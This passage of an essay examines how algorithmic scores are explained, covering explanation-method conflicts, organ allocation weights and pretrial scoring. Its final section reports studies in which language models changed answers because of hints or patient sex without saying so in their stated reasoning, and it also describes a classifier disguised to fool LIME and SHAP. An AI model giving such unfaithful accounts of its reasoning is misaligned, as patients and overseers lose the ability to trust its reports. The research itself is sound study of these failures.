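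More recent work examines why methods conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many conflicts are unsurprising because the methods calculate different things. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output with the same comparison group, and ruling out sampling error, before treating a conflict as real. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two main causes of conflict, which are correlation between inputs and interaction between them. In an interaction, one input's effect depends on another, as when a fast heart rate adds 12 points to an older patient's risk but only 4 to a younger patient's. SHAP divides that joint effect between heart rate and age, while some other methods count it in full for each. This research makes conflicts easier to understand, but someone must still decide which question a patient's explanation should answer.

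Developers also choose between models, and two models can reach the same result in different ways. In the preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared SHAP attributions for cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. For COMPAS defendants whom two of the models both labelled high-risk, one model's main factor was earlier convictions and the other's was age.

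The result probably overstates the problem, because two models that both rate a defendant "high risk" may still give him probabilities of 55% and 90%, and different probabilities can reasonably have different explanations. Still, each explanation can be faithful to its own model. The developer who chose between the models therefore also chose whether the score would depend mainly on a defendant's record, which he could have influenced, or on his age, which he could not. This choice is a trade-off, but the attribution from the chosen model does not show that there was an alternative.

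Small choices in preparing the data also affect explanations, though researchers disagree about how much. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they grouped ages into 12 bands for the explanation without changing the model, age fell from the most important factor to the fifth for one person. In another task, putting Black and White people in a single category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero.

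Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a similar test on 120 people from an older census dataset and compared the changes with the variation from rerunning the explainer. Depending on the age bands, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in the SHAP value for age even though their predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. The contrast with Hwang and colleagues' results may come partly from the number of inputs, since Patel's explanations had only 12 and theirs had more, so age could drop further in the ranking. Telling a patient only which factors mattered most may therefore be safer than giving exact numbers, at least with SHAP. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated it on the same person.

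### Hiding a forbidden input

These conflicts can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, but a developer with something to hide can also manipulate the explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that used only race to label defendants in the COMPAS data, and disguised it so that most of its explanations did not rank race as the most important feature. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at detecting hidden bias. Such combinations make deception harder, but they give a defendant no way to tell whether an explanation has been manipulated.

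The classifier's labels for real defendants still followed race, so an auditor who simply compared the labels of Black and White defendants would have seen the problem much more easily, without any explanation of individual decisions. Bordt and colleagues similarly recommend testing a tool's decisions directly where possible.

They also distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a diagnostic tool and the doctors who use it mostly want the same thing, so the company has good reason to give them useful explanations. A bail hearing is adversarial because the defendant wants to challenge the score and the people responsible for it want it to stand. Several defensible explanations usually exist, so those people can choose the one that is hardest to attack. Hospital settings can be adversarial too. A patient who suffered harm after a three-hour wait does not share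 a goal with the hospital that set the cut-off, although the nurse and the software company may share one.

### Would a simpler model solve the problem?

Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". SHAP and LIME replace a complex model with a simpler approximation, which loses some information. In the triage example, the woman's attribution would be the same if the tool gave the other three groups different risks: 4% for younger patients with a fast heart rate, 2% for older patients with a normal one and 3% for younger patients with a normal one. Being 65 or over would then lower the risk for patients with a normal heart rate, but her attribution, with its 4 points for age, would not show this.

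The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should therefore stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models, which people can read directly. She argued that this does not usually reduce accuracy on structured data such as criminal records. One of her example models predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. She reported that this model was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. The evidence from hospitals is less clear. The machine-learned eCART outperformed the points-based NEWS, but an interpretable model fitted to the same records might have performed as well as eCART.

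Interpretable rules make some value judgments much easier to see. A 19-year-old man with no record can read that his age and sex alone are enough to count against him, and his lawyer can object. But the table of four risks at the start of this section is also an interpretable model, and hospitals A and B both use it. The woman could read the whole table and still not know why they treat her differently. Rudin's rules also contain a hidden cut-off, because the method that produced them looks for a short list with as few errors as possible and counts a false positive and a false negative equally. This equal weighting is a strong moral assumption that nobody could discover by reading the rules.

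### Is accuracy enough?

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London questioned the demand that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. He argued that insisting on an interpretable model could harm patients if a black box predicts more accurately. In his view, a tool should be judged by whether careful testing shows that it is reliable for a specific task.

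Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses alerts with two conflicting explanations. The conflict did not worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. However, every alert in the study was right, so the study does not show how conflicting explanations affect clinicians when an alert is wrong. Medical AI may also cause harms that accuracy does not measure. In the doctoral thesis *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) argues that it is likely to damage trust and understanding between clinicians and patients.

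London's argument is convincing on whether we need to know how a model works. It is less useful for judging trade-offs, because A and B use the same tool and its predictions are equally accurate in both. The care-management tool was also accurate, but at predicting cost. The comparison with aspirin suggests a stricter standard than accuracy. Regulators want to know a drug's side effects as well as its benefits, and the nearest equivalent for a triage tool is the number of patients it misses or flags needlessly at the chosen cut-off.

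Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues came closer to that standard in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They argued that current explanation methods cannot give a clinician good grounds to trust an individual prediction. A heat map might show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not whether the model had detected pneumonia there or something irrelevant. They recommended thoroughly testing models on patients from different places and groups instead.

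Validation can reveal aspects of a trade-off that an attribution cannot. If A and B each published their error rates, A's report would show more false alarms and B's more missed emergencies, and separate figures for each group would show who was affected by those errors. But the results depend on which outcome researchers validate the tool against. Checking the care-management tool against cost, for example, would have missed the racial gap. The woman at B would also learn nothing about her own case from validation.

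### Contesting errors in one case

That gap is the best reason to keep explaining individual scores. In an influential 2017 paper, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that people can use counterfactual explanations to understand a decision, contest it or see what they would need to change, without having to understand the model. Suppose a clerk typed the wrong year of birth and the woman is really 50. A copy of her data would contain the mistake, but in a real tool it might be one entry among hundreds. A counterfactual that mentions her age shows her that this entry decided the result. A defendant with someone else's conviction on his file could likewise use a counterfactual to show the judge that the mistake matters.

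An explanation of one score is a useful way for a defendant to challenge a false fact when he also gets the full list of inputs and can have the score recalculated after a correction. These safeguards matter because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, an opponent can choose which explanation to give. The explanation helps much less when the defendant's facts are all correct and he thinks the court should not detain people at his level of risk. His objection is then to the policy, and he would need the court's reasons for it.

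## What would an explanation of the trade-offs contain?

A defendant who objects to a policy needs to know what the court hopes to achieve with it, how often it goes wrong and who decided how much error to accept. Philosophers have given several accounts of why he is owed this information. Much of the same kind of information is already public for three scoring systems: the US lung allocation score, the Public Safety Assessment and the UK's Transplant Benefit Score for livers.

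### Reasons as well as mechanism

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that the public needs to know a scoring tool's goal, how the developers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, and how well the tool achieves it, with the supporting tests and data. If the developers of the care-management tool had published that they measured need by cost, anyone could have asked whether some very ill people cost little because they get little care.

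Loi and colleagues object that counterfactual explanations do not justify the tool's criteria. An applicant told that a higher income would have got her the loan learns how to get one, but not why lenders should judge people by income. A counterfactual can also mislead by showing that the result would have been different for someone of another race. This looks like discrimination even if the developers used race to even out the error rates between groups.

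They also make a bolder claim, drawing on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. If a tool serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and people use it consistently, then every resulting decision is justified, including those based on a wrong prediction. A man in jail who would not have reoffended would find that hard to accept, but we accept something similar about criminal trials, which can be fair and still convict an innocent person. Trials, however, require proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a court that detains people at a 20% risk expects to be wrong about four out of five of those at the cut-off. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether that degree of error is justifiable.

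People with different moral views will not agree on how to make these trade-offs. Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), proposed that decision-makers should justify their tools by public reason, meaning reasons that all reasonable people could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. A hospital could justify counting age by saying that older patients die sooner without treatment, but not by saying that old people matter less. This test excludes some bad justifications, but it doesn't determine the cut-off, because a hospital can defend either 10% or 20% with public reasons.

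In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh starts from the individual instead of the public. She argues that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy. On her account, they need to understand an institution's rules so that they can plan around them and hold the institution to account. A defendant who learns that missed hearings count against him can make sure he attends the next one. A woman of 70 cannot change her age, so an explanation mostly helps her hold the hospital to account. Muralidharan and Savulescu list similar purposes among those commonly given for transparency, along with treating similar cases alike.

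In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall argued that Watson for Oncology, an IBM tool that ranked cancer treatments, put length of life first. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. Telling her that the tool puts survival first helps her discount its advice, but the ranking still doesn't reflect her preference. McDougall argued that designers should build tools that can take each patient's values into account, because otherwise the software brings back the paternalism that doctors have spent decades trying to leave behind.

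Her proposal works well when the decision mainly affects one patient, but not for a waiting list, where each candidate would choose the weights that put them first. A judge can't let a defendant choose the cut-off for detention either. In these cases, people have to live under a common rule that many of them would not have chosen, which strengthens the case for justifying it to them.

### Do we ask this of doctors and judges?

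A common objection, made by John Zerilli and colleagues in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), is that all this holds software to a standard that people do not meet. People have limited insight into their own decisions, and they explain them by giving ordinary practical reasons, not by describing what happened in their brains. A triage nurse may be unable to say what level of risk she tolerates, and few judges could say how many needless detentions they would accept to prevent one crime. If people's explanations are good enough, it seems unfair to demand more of a tool, especially if the demand keeps an accurate tool out of use.

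I think the objection succeeds against a demand for a complete account of a model's inner workings, but it is weaker against a demand for the reasons behind a cut-off. A cut-off should be compared with a written triage protocol or a sentencing guideline rather than with an individual nurse or judge, and we expect the people who write protocols and guidelines to publish and defend them. A cut-off also applies to everyone the tool assesses, while one harsh judge affects only the defendants in her court. Because someone had to set the cut-off, the hospital can at least be expected to know what it is.

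Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh went further in 2022, arguing that algorithms should sometimes be held to higher standards of transparency than people. That may be right, but the case for justifying trade-offs does not depend on it. Public opinion seems to favour equal standards. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people expected AI tools to justify moral decisions to the same extent as humans.

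### The US lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets US policy on who is offered a donated organ, and HRSA, a federal health agency, oversees it. A lung candidate can earn up to 100 points. HRSA publishes the maximum for each goal, which changed on 7 May 2026:

| What earns points | Maximum before | Maximum since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (one year) | 25 | 23.61 |
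| Long expected survival after a transplant (five years) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) documents in unusual detail how OPTN's lung committee arrived at the earlier weights. The committee first worked out which weights the previous policy implied. That policy offered lungs first to candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor, which for adult donors amounted to giving distance 81% of the weight and medical priority only 10%.

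The committee then invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the goals in pairs, and 196 people did so. They favoured children, survival on the waiting list, survival after transplant and candidates who are hard to match. Distance ranked low, except among people who worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and arrange their delivery. Valapour and her co-authors write that the weights can change to reflect the "collective ethos of the lung transplant community". Answers from 196 self-selected people are weak evidence of a collective ethos, though most tools have less evidence than this.

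Finally, the committee had statisticians simulate the results of different weights. These are three of the simulations, with distance at 10% in the two new versions:

| | Previous policy | Equal weight on survival before and after transplant | Twice as much weight on survival before transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 |
| Recipients who died within two years | 23.38% | 23.44% | 23.71% |

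The committee chose equal weights. Both new versions prevented many deaths, but the chosen one had 29 more deaths on the waiting list than the alternative, while about three more recipients in every 1,000 were alive after two years. The two-year figure leaves out later survival, so the trade-off may be better than it looks, and some survey participants had complained that one year was too short to judge a transplant by. Equal weighting also came closer to what participants had asked for. A patient given this explanation could see exactly what the committee chose and could disagree with it.

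Even the shape of the curve that converts days into points can have an ethical argument behind it. A lost day adds more urgency points when a candidate has few days left. Miller and Alcorn explain that one lost day removes a quarter of the time in which a suitable lung might turn up for someone who can wait four days, but 1% for someone who can wait 100 days. By contrast, every extra day of life after a transplant earns the same number of points, because the committee valued those days equally.

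The two formulas for adults are

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − WLAUC/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 23.61 × PTAUC / 1826

WLAUC is still the expected days of life in the next year without a transplant, but PTAUC now covers the first five years (1,826 days) after one.

Ruth and Paul are two invented adults who need a lung transplant. Ruth can expect to live 60 days without one, and Paul 90. Both can expect to live 1,300 days after a transplant. Both have blood type O, which earns full points for blood type, and neither gets points for antibodies or height. A lung becomes available 40 nautical miles from Paul's hospital and 600 from Ruth's. On the current distance scale, Paul gets 98.4% of the available distance points and Ruth gets 65%.

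| | Ruth, distance at 10% | Paul, distance at 10% | Ruth, distance at 15% | Paul, distance at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 14.30 | 10.73 | 13.50 | 10.14 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.80 | 17.80 | 16.81 | 16.81 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 6.50 | 9.84 | 9.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 43.60 | 43.37 | 44.78 | 46.43 |

Ruth is first in line if distance has a weight of 10%, and Paul is first if the weight is 15%. Their order switches at about 10.6%. The actual policy before May also used a gentler distance scale, under which Ruth would have led by about 1.7 points. From a list of her points, Ruth could see that she lost some because of distance, but not that she would have ranked above Paul in April.

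The reasons for the change are also on record. HRSA had found that organ procurement organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of the official order, and that the rise coincided with the introduction of the new score in 2023. The change was meant to make organisations more likely to follow the list by shortening the distances lungs travelled and reducing the number of hospitals at the top of each list. OPTN's board approved the 15% weight as an emergency measure in November 2025, by 30 votes to 2. The measure expires 12 months after it takes effect unless the board adopts it permanently.

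According to the board's meeting summary, OPTN (2025), the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score at that point, because out-of-order offers were already falling. Nine members supported the 15% weight, but only if the board considered immediate action necessary, and three abstained. In the modelling, a weight above 15% led to more deaths on the waiting list, and short candidates were particularly sensitive to the change even at 15%. The international society for heart and lung transplant professionals, ISHLT (2026), strongly opposes the new weight. It objects that the board acted before the committee's additional modelling was complete and that nobody had shown the old weight caused the out-of-order offers.

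The public could comment only after the change had taken effect. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reported that nearly 350 people had used its website to do so. In its summary for the public, HRSA listed the expected benefits and warned that the change would not completely end out-of-order offers, but did not mention short candidates. It also put the old weights in a table headed "Current Lung Composite Allocation Score", although it noted on the same page that certain changes were already in effect. So although the policy began with the best explanation of its trade-offs, its current explanation is considerably worse.

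### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment is open in a different way. These are all its published points for a new arrest:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
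| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and everyone with 9 points or more gets the top score of 6. A defendant can see from the points that being 22 counts as much as having served a sentence. The designers can answer that the points reflect prediction and not blame, but that doesn't settle whether a court should count age at all.

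Local officials make the more important choice later, when they decide what goes in each cell of the local matrix. The matrix typically has the missed-hearing score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. Suppose (the figures are invented) that police arrest 20% of people with a new-arrest score of 3, 30% of those with a 4 and 40% of those with a 5. One county requires weekly reporting for people who score 5 or higher, and another for people who score 4 or higher.

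Under the simplifying assumptions of the earlier cut-off formula, the first county's cut-off of between 30% and 40% means that it treats a preventable arrest as 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as needless weekly reporting. The second county's cut-off is between 20% and 30%, so it treats the arrest as 2.3 to 4 times as bad. A man who scores 4 has to report every week in the second county but not in the first.

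The published points cannot explain that difference to him. He would need the county's matrix, the arrest rate at each score and the reasons of whoever filled in the cells. Those reasons may be mundane. A county with few pretrial officers may save weekly reporting for the highest scores because it cannot supervise anyone else. That is still a trade-off, and a defendant's lawyer could reasonably ask for the explanation in writing.

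### The UK liver score

The Transplant Benefit Score estimates how many days a patient would live in the next five years with the liver on offer, and subtracts the number of days they would live in those five years without a transplant. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The goal sounds hard to fault, since each liver should go to the person who gains most from it. The trouble is in the five-year limit, as two invented patients show:

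| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Next five years, without | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 30 | 14 |
| Whole life, without | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gain over a whole life | 25 | 11.5 |

The older patient ranks higher, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. The score excludes any years after the fifth, which is when nearly all of the younger patient's extra years would come.

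In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), outside transplant specialists modelled scores from the records of patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit and found that the score favoured people older than 60 over younger adults with similarly severe disease. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in an essay the same year that the time limit was largely responsible. They used the case to show how a decision that looks technical can have life-or-death effects.

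Patients with liver cancer had a different problem. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, several of the same specialists reported that the score could predict longer survival without a transplant for a severely ill patient with cancer than for an equally ill patient without it, which is medically implausible. A likely cause is that many past cancer patients joined the list because of their tumour while their liver still worked fairly well, so the data made cancer look less dangerous than it is. Here the goal was fine but its translation into numbers was faulty, and that translation is the step Loi and colleagues would have us examine.

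NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme by its results. Fewer patients die on the waiting list than before 2018, and the risk of dying while waiting has become more equal across age groups. The Edinburgh study accepts both points. Transplant centres also choose the recipients of some livers themselves, so a low score does not rule out a transplant. This is a serious defence, because older patients had been more likely to die waiting. But the complaint is about lost years of life, and NHS Blood and Transplant has answered it with figures on deaths. The two sides are measuring fairness differently, much as ProPublica and Northpointe did.

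There are also decent reasons for a time limit. Doctors have less data on survival after 20 years than after five, and a score that counted whole lifetimes would push many older patients down the list. Patients could have been told these reasons from the start. The equations were available in a technical policy document, and the specialists needed them to test the score, but a formula with dozens of terms is of little use to a patient. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 on a young woman whose family had struggled to find out how the algorithm ranked her.

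### A model explanation

None of these three systems gives the affected person a single page with the goal, the errors, the decision-makers and a way to object. It would not be hard to write. Here is one for the woman in the European hospital who waited three hours at level 3, with invented figures:

> You waited three hours because our nurse placed you at level 3. Software helped her decide. It estimated a 12% chance that you would die in hospital or need intensive care, and we set it to recommend level 2, which is more urgent, at 15% or higher. We use it to get the sickest patients to a doctor first. Of every 1,000 patients last year, it recommended level 2 for 120, of whom 90 had no such emergency, and it missed 20 patients who did. It missed half the emergencies among patients over 80 and a third among everyone else. With a 10% cut-off, it would have missed 10 patients instead of 20 and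 recommended level 2 for you, but it would also have moved 70 more patients to the front without need, and others would have waited about 20 minutes longer. Our emergency care committee, which has five staff members and two patient members, chose 15% last March by five votes to two. The majority thought that longer waits would do more harm, while the other two members wanted 10%. We attach the facts we used about you. If any are wrong, you can tell us and we will recalculate your result. If you think the cut-off is wrong, you can write to the committee even if all your facts are right. It will reply within 30 days and publish objections, without names, before it reviews the cut-off next March.

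The letter gives counts instead of terms like "false negative rate", and it explains what the alternative would have meant for her and for other people. She can object to the facts or to the policy, and the letter says where to send each objection. A court could use its matrix and a validation study to write a similar page for a defendant. Most hospitals would find the second and third paragraphs the hardest to write, because they would have to measure the tool's errors on their own patients first.

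### What she still would not know

The letter might convince her that the committee was careful, but not that it was right. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. The participants disagreed about which facts mattered and how much, four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. The study was small and used hypothetical cases, but it suggests that informed people will keep disagreeing about weights. Comments on the lung score also suggest this. One commenter who had the full list of weights wanted urgency restored to 25 points and more points for living donors, but didn't say which candidates should get fewer.

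A committee's reasons are also harder to report than its decision. The five members who voted for 15% may each have had a different reason, and one may have wanted 20% and settled for less. Official reasons can leave things out. OPTN said it changed the lung score to simplify logistics and improve compliance, but a later meeting summary, OPTN (2026), describes the change as a response to a directive from HRSA, and ISHLT suspects that HRSA's concerns about scores for other organs influenced the board. Publishing the votes, dissents and rejected options would help, though it would not reveal what each member was thinking.

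She also cannot tell whether the software really uses a cut-off of 15%. The hospital may be as mistaken about its own software as the Dutch probation service was about OxRec. The hospital could guard against this by publishing a set of invented patients with their correct results, and paying an independent tester to run them through the live system after every update. She would then have to trust the tester, but would no longer have to rely on the hospital's word alone.

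## Can a language model report its own ethical reasoning?

A language model can write reasons for its own answer, whereas people have to supply the reasons for a risk score. If a nurse asks a model which of two patients should get the only specialist appointment, it may choose the first and say that he lives alone and would suffer more from waiting. This explanation reads like a justification from a hospital committee. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to provide rationales as one reason language models are promising for emergency triage.

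A language model writes its reasons in the same way as the rest of its answer, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It can produce a good moral argument for a ranking that had another cause. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a man of 54 or a woman of 26 was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, usually citing skills and character. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned sex.

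### How to test a stated reason

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add or change something that should not matter, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved in the direction of the change.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the change.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose explanation mentions the change / all influenced answers

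Suppose a misleading hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the explanations for 10 of those 40 mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 60 answers because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2023. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the working mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

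Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader than in Chen's study, so these results don't show that models have since become more faithful. The overall rate also depends on the method of counting, and a second method gave 82.6% for the same answers.

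The models' working mentioned the hint in 79.4% of cases when it claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but in only 53.9% when it came from a professor. Hospital records contain many senior doctors' opinions, so a clinical tool could realistically follow an expert's view without saying so. It also matters which text people see. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so a patient who received only the final answer would have had no sign of the hint.

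### Faithfulness in medical answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did in 51% of cases. Someone who tells a model the answer may expect it to comply, so these results are better evidence of whether models disclose what influenced their answers than of their medical judgment.

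The researchers also deleted the passages that each explanation cited, one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This suggests many of the cited facts had no influence on the answer, although deleting a relevant fact may also change nothing if another fact supports the same answer.

Matton and colleagues measured how much individual facts in 30 medical questions influenced a model's answers. In one question, a 19-year-old woman who appeared to have an eating disorder had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and the model had to choose a long-term treatment. Removing the statement that she arrived alert changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than removing any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned her alertness. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect on the answers.

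These results come from older models and small samples, but a more accurate model will not necessarily give more faithful explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that clinical models' explanations were often less faithful when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and warns that a fluent but empty explanation may lead clinicians to generalise unsafely to new cases.

Some researchers think the standard test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention does not prove the hint had any influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up as the model writes, mostly without being mentioned. Each sentence could then describe a real step in the reasoning. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it would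 not reassure a patient whose sex was the omitted influence. In a study of hiring decisions, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that the candidate's gender affected the decision without appearing in the reasoning in five of seven models, and that race or ethnicity did so in five.

### The same patient with a different description

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, took the records of 9,346 visits to a Boston emergency department and made a second version of each with the patient's sex and first name swapped. They asked five models to give each version a triage level from 1 to 5. The level differed between the two versions in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other models in between. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version less urgent about 2.15 times as often as it rated the male version less urgent. For Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34,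 and the other three models showed little or no consistent difference in either direction.

Checking calibration, a common fairness test, would not have detected DeepSeek's bias, because the model's levels corresponded to hospital admission about equally well for men and women. Only the paired comparison showed the difference.

When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, four of the five changed the triage level more often between the two versions, and the levels from all five agreed less with those that hospital staff had assigned. So a hospital that asks for an explanation may also get a different triage level. Removing name, sex and age worked better, at least for Gemini, whose rate of changed levels fell from 11.7% to 0.5%. DeepSeek's bias against women also disappeared, but some of it returned when the researchers restored age, which a triage nurse would normally want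 to know.

In a larger experiment in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 social descriptions, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the description labelled the patient Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

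In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a version of GPT-5 make 30,618 choices between two patients for a place in a programme such as home monitoring. The instructions stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table shows how far each description moved a patient's chance of selection from 50% when the other patient was otherwise similar.

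| Description | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Major donor to the hospital | Not a donor | −18.0 |
| Friend of the hospital's leadership | No connection | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | −19.5 |

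Someone who thinks hospitals should compensate for disadvantage might welcome much of this pattern, but the model applied that principle inconsistently, ranking unemployed patients below people with low-status jobs. It also picked whichever patient came first in the prompt 76.6% of the time, although no moral theory would count that order as a reason. The experiment probably exaggerates the effects, since the model could not declare a tie or suggest drawing lots. It also covers only one model on one day. Gandhi and Balas collected choices and priority scores but no explanations.

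The direction of bias is hard to predict. Wealth helped patients get scans in Omar's experiment, while status put them at a disadvantage in this one. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen rated women's need for pain medication lower but recommended more transfers for uninsured patients. A hospital would have to test the model it plans to use on the intended task.

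### Which values do medical models express?

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 short medical dilemmas, each with a proposed action to approve or reject. Meta's small Llama-3-8B approved the action in 16.7% of cases, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 approved it in 38.9% to 44.4%. On average, two models gave the same answer in 79% of cases, so a hospital that switched from one to another would get a different recommendation about one time in five. DeepSeek-R1 gave inconsistent answers in 15% of cases when the researchers asked the same question three times.

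Summarising a model's values with a label such as "utilitarian" could mislead patients. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, models and people rated the options in several dilemmas, including one about using a patient's organs to save several others. The models gave that option low ratings, as most people did, and did not consistently favour maximising welfare across the dilemmas.

A model's values can also change with the role it is given. Young and Matthews cite a study in which medical models' diagnoses stayed fairly stable across assigned personas, but their judgments about which recommendations were relevant varied. The effect seems larger in criminal cases. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 432,000 decisions and found that a juror's assigned political ideology strongly affected the severity of the verdict.

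In a real product, the hospital or software company writes the model's role into instructions that the patient never sees. One sentence in those instructions could shift many recommendations, much as a cut-off does. The instructions are already in plain language, unlike the model's internal calculations, so a hospital could publish them.

### Judges who use language models

A few judges have disclosed using chatbots. In 2023, the Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy and included the answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court later accepted this because he had reached his decision before using it. In a 2024 insurance case, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking chatbots whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". Other cases came to light through mistakes. In October 2025, two US federal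 judges acknowledged that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to help draft orders that the judges had to withdraw. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

In England and Wales, the latest edition of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) allows judges to use AI if this is consistent with their duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. The accompanying announcement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), stresses that judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and reminds them not to enter private information into public tools.

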